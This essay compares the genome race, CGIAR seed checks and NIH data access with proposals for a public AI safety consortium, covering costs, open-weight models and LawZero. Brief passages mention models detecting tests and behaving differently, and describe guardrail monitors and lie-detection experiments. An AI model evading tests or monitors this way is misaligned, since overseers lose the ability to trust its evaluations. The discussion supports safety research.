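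To test this, they cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way. A standard program reassembled it, with half of the sequence in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random reads at fivefold coverage, the equivalent figure was only 11,000 letters. They also noted that Celera had used public maps to place its sequence on the chromosomes.

Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera two weeks later in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They said that the company had cut up 677,708 separate fragments, most of them in rough condition, rather than a finished chromosome. When they repeated the test with all the public data and allowed for small errors, the length of the reassembled pieces fell to 6,800 letters, about the size of the original fragments. They argued that Celera's own 27 million paired reads had put the fragments in order, because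 half of Celera's sequence lay in ordered groups more than 3.5 million letters long, compared with 270,000 for the public draft. But they conceded that neither of their assemblies was a "pure" test of the whole-genome method.

The best evidence came out two years later, when Istrail, Sutton and colleagues published *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*. The paper compared the nearly complete public sequence of 2003 with Celera's new assembly of December 2001. Celera had made that assembly with better software and without the public sequence, although it used 104,000 public pairs of reads from the ends of long fragments.

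| Assembly | Share of the 2003 sequence it contained | Share of that in consistent order |
|---|---|---|
| Public draft, December 2000 | 87% | 73% |
| Celera with public data, January 2001 | 88% | 79% |
| Public version, December 2001 | 93% | 77% |
| Celera without the public sequence, December 2001 | 93% | 96% |

*Celera defends human sequence* (Holding 2004) quotes Venter's hope that this would end "all this whining" about the public data. This did show that Celera's method could produce a very good draft, but about half of what the assembly lacked was in long stretches of DNA that are repeated almost exactly. *Refining the genome*, in The Scientist, describes a later study in which Evan Eichler and colleagues found that the method worked well for 95 percent of the gene-containing DNA but failed on the largest of these duplications.

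Waterston and his co-authors were therefore right that the 2001 paper had not shown what Celera claimed, but the public side was wrong to the extent that it thought the method could not work. *The slide rule and the calculator* (2001), an opinion piece in *Genome Biology*, argued at the time that Celera used the public data only because "it would have been stupid not to". The later assembly largely supports this, although Celera would have needed more time. *Craig Venter Reflections* (2026), a genomics blog post, observes that scientists now sequence every genome by some form of whole-genome shotgun. They can also link reads over much longer distances than Celera could.

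Waterston and colleagues concluded from Celera's use of their data that "when speed truly matters, openness is the answer." A public AI laboratory that published everything would help its rivals in the same way, which is an advantage only if people want more capable AI sooner.

### What the rivalry changed

The finished sequence arrived two years before the original 2005 target, and most of it was available in draft by mid-2000. Competition from Celera was only part of the reason. The Whitehead centre had begun to overhaul its methods months before Venter's announcement, because it was producing too little and was about to lose its funding. The public laboratories had also been asking for faster machines for some time. They would probably have beaten the target without a competitor, though perhaps not by two years.

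The effect on cost is less clear. *The slide rule and the calculator* claims that competition made the genome cheaper, but gives no accounts to support this. Two groups paid to sequence much of the same DNA, and the public laboratories had to buy new machines in a hurry. The Whitehead order alone would have cost $37.5 million at the price Sulston gives. Skipping the map could not have saved much, because Waterston and colleagues put mapping and preparation at about a tenth of the cost of sequencing.

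The quality of the public sequence suffered at first. Maher (2002), in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, reports that the genome scientist Philip Green disagreed with the common view that competition from Celera had been good for the project. He argued that it encouraged shortcuts that could compromise the result. Celera's scientists counted one ordering mistake for every 70,000 letters of the public draft. The public laboratories could correct these mistakes later because they still had the DNA fragments, the map and the money to continue, though the money was the least certain. When Collins spoke at a conference in April 2000, somebody asked why the public effort was continuing if Celera had already finished. If enough members of Congress had asked the same question, scientists might have had only the draft for years.

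Rivalry led the public side to defend free access more strongly, but it did not lead Celera to adopt free access. When the company began, it promised to release data every three months. Critics objected that the public laboratories released theirs daily, and Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. Celera eventually restricted how anyone could use its human data.

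The threat of private ownership also brought the public project more support from drug companies, some of which had paid for open genetic data before. In 1998 Celera and other companies planned to sell catalogues of single-letter differences between people's DNA, which can affect disease risk and how people respond to drugs. In April 1999 ten large drug companies joined the Wellcome Trust to fund a free catalogue. The Trust contributed $14 million and each company contributed $3 million.

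But the public project began making decisions less openly. The five big laboratories settled the new timetable before telling their partners in Germany, France and Japan. André Rosenthal, who led a laboratory in Jena, had risked his career to persuade the German government to accept daily data release, and he got the impression from the announcement that the project no longer needed him. The project's leaders later apologised. They let the smaller partners keep certain regions of the genome, but only if they could keep up.

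### Should a public laboratory join the AI race?

Scientists could correct the genome draft later, but an AI developer that rushes its safety tests may be unable to correct its mistakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time and money for learning how to control very capable systems, and would make both countries more secretive. The paper adds that, as in any arms race, the other side may win, and fear of its winning may start a war. The argument relies mainly on reasoning and comparisons with nuclear weapons, because nobody has measured how much competition affects how careful AI developers are.

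Supporters of a public laboratory can point to the genome project's success in preventing a monopoly. In 1998 the public laboratories were the only group likely to stop one company from controlling access to the human genome. In AI, several companies compete and some give their models away, so another free model would change less. A free public model could matter a great deal if those companies merged or stopped publishing their weights.

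A public laboratory could also set a standard. The Bermuda Principles gave journalists and politicians something to compare with Celera's terms, and Clinton and Blair endorsed the idea behind them. If a public AI laboratory published its full safety results before every release, companies would find it harder to call this impractical. But Celera kept its restrictions even after Clinton and Blair's statement, so governments would probably have to require publication by law before companies followed the laboratory's example.

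The most persuasive argument is that governments would gain knowledge of their own. In April 2000 Celera announced elevenfold coverage of the human genome. Many journalists accepted the claim, but the public scientists used the same machines and knew that Celera could not have read that much DNA. They soon found that Celera had counted the full length of each fragment, although it had read only a few hundred letters at each end. A government whose own staff had trained a large model could question an AI company's safety claims with the same confidence. It might gain much of this knowledge more cheaply by training small models and testing other people's large ones, as Britain's AI Security Institute tests them now.

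Whether a new entrant makes the race more dangerous depends partly on how close it is to the leader. A developer with a two-month lead can spend almost two months on extra tests and still release its model first. A public laboratory one month behind the leader would halve that margin, while one a year behind wouldn't change it. A weak laboratory would therefore add little pressure, but it would also do little to break a monopoly.

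A strong public laboratory could promise not to release a model until it was safe, whatever its rivals did. The genome project shows how hard such a promise is to keep. Sulston and Waterston had built their laboratories around accurate, finished sequence, yet only nine months after Venter's announcement the project decided to prioritize a draft. Its leaders had good reasons, including the fear that Congress would cancel the project. Ministers who had spent billions on a public AI laboratory would also want to know why a company was ahead of it.

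Racing can also pull people away from slower work. In 1999 the Sanger Centre tried to triple its output while finishing chromosome 22 and searching for DNA differences for the drug companies. By the autumn it was so far behind on the search that it nearly lost the contract. In an AI laboratory, safety researchers might end up fixing problems with the next training run because they are the best engineers available.

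How governments describe a new laboratory also matters. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to build AI far beyond human ability, and think American sources have largely created the impression that it is. They warn that if the United States acts on this belief, China may feel compelled to race. A consortium of American allies that presented itself as the democratic entry in the race could have the same effect, even if its models were mediocre.

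### How far can one developer slow the race?

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and work on keeping its models to their intended aims. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. In December the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Its median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

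The effect is probably so small because other developers are still working and Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments. If three developers are level and one stops for six weeks, the date on which the first of them builds a dangerous system may not change. If the one that stops is ten days ahead, the delay is at most ten days. The delay is the full six weeks only if all three stop.

The estimate comes from a model and could be wrong. It measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well Anthropic will protect its next system, so the company may gain more from the pause than the figure suggests. Other developers might also follow its example. Still, a consortium could expect to achieve little by slowing down alone, because the race would continue without it, just as Celera would have kept sequencing if the public laboratories had stopped to finish each chromosome properly.

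Some people conclude that a responsible developer should get far ahead and then use its lead to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument for the United States in 2024. Rendall and colleagues reply that getting ahead could provoke China, and that a government that had just won a race might not want to spend its lead on safety. They cite the Trump administration's record on AI safety as a reason for doubt. Brundage's plan for a coalition of companies and countries has the same difficulty, although it would have more members who could object if the leader decided to hurry.

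### An inspection agency instead

Some campaigners for limits on AI consider a public laboratory a distraction. They expect governments would fund only one that trails the companies by two or three generations of models and does little for safety. They think a pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies would do far more, but they don't expect it to happen. They would rather governments used their limited time and influence to agree on "red lines", things that no AI developer may do, and then set up an agency to check that developers comply.

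Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. They also point out that political agreement often comes before the technical details. Governments agreed in Vienna in 1985 to protect the ozone layer, but didn't set limits on particular chemicals until two years later, in Montreal.

This argument assumes that the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforcement rather than knowledge. That is partly true, since a developer can ignore a bad test result, but inspectors also need tests they can trust. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that a nuclear inspector weighing uranium doesn't face. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong.

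Inspectors could at least count advanced chips, measure a data centre's electricity use and ask what its operator is training. But better methods steadily reduce the compute a developer needs. If the compute required for some dangerous ability fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations that is just low enough to prevent it today would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> after three years. By then many more data centres could reach the lower limit, and the agency would have to watch all of them.

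A research consortium could therefore develop tests and detection methods, and an inspection agency could decide who had to use them. The consortium wouldn't need to build a frontier model for this, so it could stay out of the race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends both an agency and a joint project to develop AI, along with national regulation and a treaty. If a joint project sold models, however, its staff should not take part in inspecting its competitors.

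Research may also be easier to start, because a few countries can fund shared tests, while an inspection agency can do little until the main AI powers let it in. Rivals have some reason to share safety methods even without a treaty, because no country benefits when another loses control of a dangerous technology. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But if campaigners are right that governments will only pursue one idea at a time, limits and inspection are probably the better choice, because a shared test doesn't restrain a developer who ignores it.

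### When one exclusive project would end the race

A merged project could take its time if nobody outside it could catch up. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists this as one of the two main benefits of such a project, along with making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The project would need its monopoly only briefly, and a pause of even a few months while AI was improving very fast could be hugely valuable.

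To keep that monopoly, governments would have to know where the world's advanced chips were and be able to check how large data centres used them. They would also have to stop outsiders from stealing the project's models, since a rival with a stolen model would catch up immediately. The threat of losing AI-related trade, Forethought's penalty for breaking the limit on training, might deter most countries, and members would also be able to buy the most advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at general AI in 37 countries, but only a few of those countries could pay for the largest training runs.

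The United States and China would be much harder to deter. Either could probably bear the loss of trade, and nobody can safely use force against a country with nuclear weapons. An exclusive project would work only if both joined it or both accepted its limits. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. China could raise a similar objection to a project in which the United States held most of the votes. Forethought says its plan is more feasible because other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions, but that is more likely to persuade the United States than China.

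Forethought has also become less sure that the project is desirable. The note says AI's ability to improve itself may have a milder effect than its author first expected, and companies may learn to control their systems for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, the project would gain less from its monopoly, but the danger of concentrating so much power would remain. Another note in the series, *AGI and World Government*, warns that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI improved quickly enough afterward.

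A narrower monopoly might be easier to accept. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests holding back the most dangerous abilities and speeding up the most helpful. Governments could allow only the project to work on highly capable systems that act on their own, and let companies compete to build medical or educational tools. But inspectors would then have to judge what a system could do, which is harder than measuring how much compute went into it.

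Companies would also have to accept the merger. Celera's talks with the public project failed over who could sell the human data. But Celera had worked well with public scientists on the fruit fly, whose genome was worth much less to the company. It put the fly sequence in public databases without restrictions, although the lead public scientist had to hold it to the agreement. AI companies may likewise share safety tests long before they share their best models. Governments would probably have to buy the companies out or compel them to join.

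Even a complete merger would not remove all the pressure to hurry. The five public genome laboratories were partners, but each had to report its output every week and risked losing part of its share of the genome to a faster laboratory. Sulston writes that some of them didn't care about beating Celera but had to keep up with those who did. An AI project that hired several companies and gave the most compute to whichever made the fastest progress would recreate the race among those companies. It would also have to reward teams for finding faults, even when the faults delayed everyone.

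## Whether a public consortium could keep pace with private AI laboratories

The public genome laboratories had more money than Celera, their private competitor. Celera began with $300 million from Perkin-Elmer, while the US government alone spent $3.8 billion on the Human Genome Project between 1988 and 2003, according to the research organisation Battelle, and the Wellcome Trust added more. In AI, the private side has much more money. A consortium would also start behind the companies, which would keep improving their models while it hired its first engineers.

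### The costs on one scale

In 2026 dollars, the genome project's $3.8 billion is about $7.6 billion, because American consumer prices have roughly doubled since the late 1990s, when the project spent most of its money. CGIAR's 2024 revenue of $1.05 billion becomes about $1.1 billion after adding about 5 percent for inflation. The Centre for Future Generations priced its European "CERN for AI" at €30–35 billion over three years, which is $36–42 billion at an assumed $1.15 to the euro and with the same 5 percent for inflation.

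*The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

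| | Original figure | Per year, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project (US government only) | $3.8 billion over 16 years | $0.5 billion |
| CGIAR, all revenue | $1.05 billion in 2024 | $1.1 billion |
| European "CERN for AI" | €30–35 billion over 3 years | $12–14 billion |
| Anthropic, compute only | Nearly $10 billion in one quarter | About $40 billion |
| OpenAI, compute only | $50 billion in 2026 | $50 billion |

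OpenAI therefore spends the genome project's whole American budget on compute about every eight weeks, and CGIAR's yearly revenue every eight days.

The comparison is a little unfair to the consortium, because AI companies use much of their compute to answer customers' queries, and a research body could leave most of that to others. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese developer Z.ai devoted 58 percent of its spending to compute for research and training. A public laboratory would mainly have to match a company's spending on that kind of compute.

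Even so, the planned European budget has quickly shrunk relative to OpenAI's spending. In 2025, when the Centre published its blueprint, OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute, and the planned annual budget was roughly three quarters of that. It is about a quarter of OpenAI's 2026 spending. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, so building one would take about the whole three-year budget. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and expects to have more than ten in 2027.

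Safety research needs far less money than building a frontier model. If a consortium employed 500 researchers and engineers at $500,000 each, including overheads, and spent $500 million a year on compute for experiments, those costs would come to $750 million a year. It would also need coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. For 500 people over 250 working days, that adds $300 million. The total is $1.05 billion a year, almost exactly what CGIAR received in 2024 and at most a tenth of what a frontier model would cost. The staff numbers are invented, but governments and foundations have raised this much before, despite their reluctance to pay for what others will get free.

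### A target that moves

The roughly three billion letters of the human genome did not change while the Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003. A laboratory working at half its rival's speed would finish later but with the same sequence, so Celera's advantage over the public project was temporary.

AI developers have no such finish line. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that rate, if governments agreed today to build a frontier laboratory and it took two years to hire staff, obtain chips and train a model as good as today's best, the leaders would by then be about 28 points ahead. Epoch AI likens a gap of 8 points to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the new laboratory would be about three and a half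 such steps behind.

If the consortium then improved by 14 points a year, as its rivals did, it would stay 28 points behind. To close the gap, it would have to improve faster than its better-funded rivals. At 21 points a year, it would gain 7 points on them each year and catch up four years after opening, or six years after the governments' agreement.

Assuming a steady rate may also be too generous. Suppose the leaders gain 14 points in the first year, then 20, 26 and 32 in the next three. A laboratory that followed the same path two years later would start 34 points behind and be 58 points behind after two more years, even though the delay was still two years.

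Some useful goals stay fixed. A hospital that needs reliable translation between two languages doesn't need a better translator every six months, and the cost of reaching any fixed standard falls as methods and chips improve. For such work, a latecomer can gain from waiting, much as the genome laboratories gained from faster machines. The moving target is therefore a strong objection only if a public laboratory aims to lead, rather than to provide a service that is good enough.

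### Chips, power and purchasing rules

A consortium with enough money might still struggle to buy compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026 and reported that even this would not meet demand. Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Chipmakers and power companies will naturally give priority to buyers who can commit to orders of that size, which a consortium can't do if its members vote on its funding every year.

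Delay also reduces a public cluster's share of the world's new AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, a cluster equal to 1 percent of new capacity when a government approved it would equal only about 0.16 percent if it took two years to arrive.

Public purchasing is often slower than private purchasing. Governments normally have to publish a specification, invite bids and let losing bidders object. These rules exist to prevent corruption and favouritism, but a specification can go out of date before anyone signs the contract. Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER, is a fairly good example. EuroHPC chose the German research centre at Jülich as its host in June 2022 and signed the main contract in October 2023, and the machine was inaugurated in September 2025. A consortium could save time by renting capacity,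 or if its founding agreement allowed it to negotiate directly with suppliers.

Governments have some advantages. They own land, can speed up permits and grid connections, and already run supercomputers, such as the one Switzerland used to train Apertus. But the Centre for Future Generations says that European AI projects have repeatedly run short of computing power, money and concentrated talent, and that the EU's existing AI Factories programme is too small for frontier work.

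The Centre still thinks a newcomer has a chance, because the success of the poorly resourced Chinese company DeepSeek showed that the developer with the most money need not win. Epoch AI partly supports this view, finding that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Staying close is evidently much cheaper than leading, perhaps because followers can copy methods that others have already paid to discover. But this doesn't show that a follower can overtake the leaders on the same budget.

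### What it would cost to hire the staff

OpenAI and Anthropic can pay researchers more than almost any public body can. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated yearly revenue per employee at about $6.5 million for OpenAI and $14 million for Anthropic. A company earning that much per employee can afford a very high salary for someone who makes its models slightly better.

Doubling the cost of each of the 500 staff in the earlier example, to $1 million, would add $250 million a year. This would raise a safety consortium's budget by about a quarter and the European frontier laboratory's by about 2 percent. The frontier laboratory's difficulty would therefore be political rather than financial, because a minister would have to explain why a public employee earned several times as much as the head of government. Universities and public laboratories recruit people who could earn more elsewhere by offering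 them work they believe in and the freedom to publish. A frontier laboratory working in secret could offer much less freedom to publish.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The leading companies also use their own models to develop the next ones. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its coding agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

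Suppose a researcher spends half her time on tasks that take two to four hours, and agents do 46 percent of that work for her. She saves 23 percent of her time and can do about 1.3 years' work in a year. The true gain could be smaller, because she has to check what the agents produce, or larger, because agents can work on many tasks at once.

A consortium could buy the same agents, but later and at a higher price. A company can use a new model internally before it goes on sale, and pays only what the model costs to run. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at OpenAI use as much as $23,000 of agent work a day, which is $5.75 million per person over 250 working days. The British-led Alignment Project offers grants of up to C$1.8 million (Government of Canada, 2025), which would last about eleven weeks at that rate, although the project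 also gives researchers compute separately. Epoch AI found in October that agent spending by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month.

Agents also make a shortage of chips a greater handicap. A team whose agents can design fifty experiments a week gains little if it has the compute to run only five. The companies have both agents and chips, so automation will probably widen their lead over a public laboratory trying to build the same thing. The effect on a safety team is more mixed. Forty people with good agents may be able to build and maintain tests that would once have needed a hundred people, even if a company's staff can do more.

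### Starting from open-weight models

A consortium doesn't need to train a model from scratch, because it can start with an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a broad set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in early November, and it grew by a day for each day without a better open release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

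Other measurements give longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, eight of which had private questions.

| Measurement | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, broad ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, broad ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
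| Mozilla, length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The delay is longest on private tests, probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka's figure of three months may therefore understate how far open models lag. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

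All these delays are much shorter than two years. Suppose a consortium takes a model that is four months behind the leaders and spends six months adapting and testing it. Its version comes out ten months behind. At the recent rate of progress, that is a gap of about 12 points, compared with 28 for the laboratory that started from nothing. When a better open model appears, the consortium can switch to it.

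The drawback of relying on companies' open models is that a company can always keep its next one private. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. The gap between open and closed models may also grow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that it had widened slightly since October 2025, and according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A consortium with few users would have too little feedback to do the same.

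### Which safety questions need the newest models

For many experiments, an open-weight model is better than a newer one available only through a company's website, because researchers can examine the open model's internal calculations, retrain it and deliberately damage it. They might train it to lie about one subject and test whether a detection method finds the lie, or teach it to refuse dangerous requests and measure how much further training it takes to remove the refusal. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the experiment on the same weights.

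Open weights are less helpful for studying how a model came to behave as it does. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. If one of these models deceives its users, outsiders can't easily tell whether it learned to from the text it was first trained on or from later training. Apertus is much weaker, but it comes with its data, which makes it valuable for such studies.

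Dangers that first appear in the newest systems need to be studied before open models with the same abilities exist. If open models reach a given level of hacking ability six or seven months after closed ones, a consortium that relied on them would start studying the danger that much later. Some evidence never becomes public, and only the company has complete records of how it trained a model, what its agents did inside its own network and what went wrong. A method that works on an older model may also fail on a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model detects that it is being tested.

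Researchers could develop a method in public and ask a company to try it on a private model. Suppose a lie detector catches 90 percent of planted lies in an open model. The company plants similar lies in its newest model, runs the detector and reports that it caught 60 percent. The consortium learns that its method works less well on the newer model, and the company doesn't have to reveal its weights or training methods. But the company would have to agree in advance to report the result, whatever it was. For this kind of research, a binding agreement on access would probably be more useful to the consortium than spending money on its own frontier model.

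### What LawZero has built and raised

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, comes closer than any other current organisation to a publicly funded laboratory for safe AI. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, launched it in June 2025 with about US$30 million. A Gates Foundation grant later helped bring the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources.

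Canada and Germany then gave LawZero far more. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) records that their February 2026 declaration named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the two governments. They went from declaration to funding announcement in seven months, which is very quick for public money, and did so without a treaty. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with two data centre companies.

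The organisation had about 40 staff in July and hoped to have 100 within a year and eventually well over 300, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). It is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, which is meant to learn from statements known to be true or false and to predict what is true, whereas most commercial models learn to imitate what people write. Scientist AI is also meant to have no goals of its own, including pleasing the user or keeping itself running.

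LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for other companies' models. It would examine another AI system's past and planned actions, estimate whether the next one might cause harm, and block it if the risk was too high. LawZero has argued formally that accuracy and safety support each other in such a system, because the honesty that makes its predictions useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. The argument applies only to systems that meet its conditions, and LawZero has yet to train one on a large scale.

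A guardrail must also be very accurate to be usable. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 99 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the others will stop 99 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Many developers would find that too disruptive. The guardrail must be able to identify the purpose of a more advanced system's actions, too. Checking an action is often easier than planning it, so the guardrail may not have to be as capable as the system it monitors, but it can't fall too far behind.

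LawZero has avoided the most expensive part of competing with private laboratories by trying to make other developers' models safer, although its managers haven't ruled out building a complete rival to ChatGPT later. C$300 million would pay for about a day and a half of compute at OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending. LawZero is also not yet building a commons. It is looking for a product it can sell, and Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, described the grant as an investment in Canada's own AI capacity. Canada and Germany could make free access to the guardrail a condition of later payments if they want every developer to be able to use it.

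### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Bengio wants more safety staff at the leading companies to join organisations like his, LawZero. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of releasing the next model. He wrote that LawZero had no shareholders to answer to and planned to raise billions more, but that it and similar groups lacked time and people.

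He also conceded that there were real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. A safety researcher at a company can study a model before its release and may persuade managers to delay it. If she leaves, a less cautious person may take her place. Ho and colleagues worried that a public safety project could draw such researchers away from companies.

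Bengio is recruiting for his own organisation, so he isn't a neutral adviser on whether safety staff should leave AI companies, but the companies have an interest in keeping them. Nobody has measured how often safety staff change a company's decisions. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, told *Time* that colleagues were almost resigned to the race and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. If that is typical, many safety staff have less influence than the argument for staying assumes. But a few may be able to stop a dangerous release, and persuading them to leave would be a serious mistake.

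Whether a researcher should move to a public body probably depends on her work. If she develops methods that she could test equally well on open-weight models, she loses little by moving, and everyone can then use what she finds. Moving ten such people to LawZero would have increased its July staff by a quarter, while their departure would have made little difference to a large company. Someone who investigates incidents inside a company, or tests models before release, would lose access to what she studies.

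Departures don't automatically help a consortium either. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, then gave up on the industry altogether when he left, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). A consortium would have to offer such people enough compute to do serious work and a salary they could live on in an expensive city. It could also send researchers to work inside a company for a year or two. They would return with experience of the newest systems, though the company would surely insist on deciding how much of it they could publish.

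## What can safely be released to everyone

A public consortium would have to limit what its researchers publish, though for different reasons than a company. CIMMYT could send wheat to strangers, and the Human Genome Project could publish the human reference sequence, because neither is of much use to someone who wants to do harm. A capable AI model that can help a hospital repair its software can also help an attacker break into it.

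Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains why this makes AI riskier to publish than ordinary software. Anyone with a copy can disable the safeguards, or train the model further until it has dangerous abilities it lacked when the developer tested it. If someone finds a serious fault, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it, and a criminal who benefits from the fault won't. Seger and colleagues thought openness had done more good than harm for most software and most AI up to then, but they expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

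### Checking seed before it leaves

CIMMYT checked seed before sending it out. Seed can carry fungi, viruses and insects, and a disease that has spread through a new country is about as hard to recall as a downloaded model. *Phytosanitary Interventions for Safe Global Germplasm Exchange* (Kumar, Cuervo and colleagues, 2021) describes how a virus from East Asia set off an epidemic in East African maize, and how a fungus from South America brought wheat blast to Bangladesh. CGIAR's centres have to be especially careful because they collect seed from all over the world and send it out again, mostly to developing countries. Many of these countries can't inspect imports properly or contain an outbreak.

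CIMMYT set up a Seed Health Unit in the late 1980s, according to Byerlee and Dubin. Kumar and colleagues date it to 1993, when six centres established such units as independent bodies. That year CIMMYT sent out no bread wheat nurseries because of concern about Karnal bunt, a fungal disease that travels on seed. To keep sharing seed, it has since multiplied its outgoing wheat seed near Mexicali, in an area free of the disease, and its laboratory tests all wheat seed that enters or leaves. CGIAR guidance allows no Karnal bunt spores.

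The health units approve or block each transfer, which Kumar and colleagues call a "go/no-go" decision. Staff inspect the growing plants, test the seed for about 320 pests and diseases, and treat or replace whatever is infected. The receiving country's quarantine agency sets its own conditions, and the sending country's agency certifies that the seed meets them. In 2019 the units tested 152,469 samples and rejected 13,248, or about 9 percent, according to *Germplasm Acquisition and Distribution by CGIAR Genebanks*.

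An AI consortium could copy much of this. It could give a separate unit the power to stop a release, so that the people who built a model don't decide alone whether it is safe to publish.

Removing a dangerous ability from a model would be harder than cleaning wheat, though. Karnal bunt spores contribute nothing to wheat's usefulness, so CIMMYT can remove them and send the same variety. A model's ability to hack depends on the same knowledge that makes it good at programming. A virus in a cassava cutting is a closer comparison, because it lives inside the plant's cells and is slow and expensive to remove. Testers also have to know what to look for. Kumar and colleagues report large gaps in knowledge about the pests of minor crops, and AI testers may likewise miss an ability that nobody thought to test for.

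### Genetic data that scientists must apply for

The Human Genome Project published a reference sequence, which describes human DNA in general. Medical researchers later collected DNA and health records from many thousands of patients. Publishing all of this could reveal who had which illness, even with the names removed. The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules* reported in 2014 that researchers had identified people from anonymised data.

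NIH therefore puts such records behind controlled access. Under the procedure in Federal Register (2026), a scientist and her institution file a request, and a Data Access Committee approves or refuses it. Approved users must not share the data with anyone not covered by the request, and must destroy their copies when the project ends. In December 2025 NIH (2025) proposed minimum standards for any such database: prior review of requests, identity checks, strong computer security and limits on access from certain countries. A website that only asks users to register would not meet these standards. NIH suggested that summary results, such as how common a genetic variant is among patients, might not need these controls.

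Some NIH-funded servers let scientists use genetic data they never see. A cheap DNA test reads only some positions in a person's genome. A scientist can upload the results to one of these servers, which compares them with a large private collection of more complete sequences and returns estimates of the positions the test skipped. An AI consortium could similarly let people query a model without releasing its weights.

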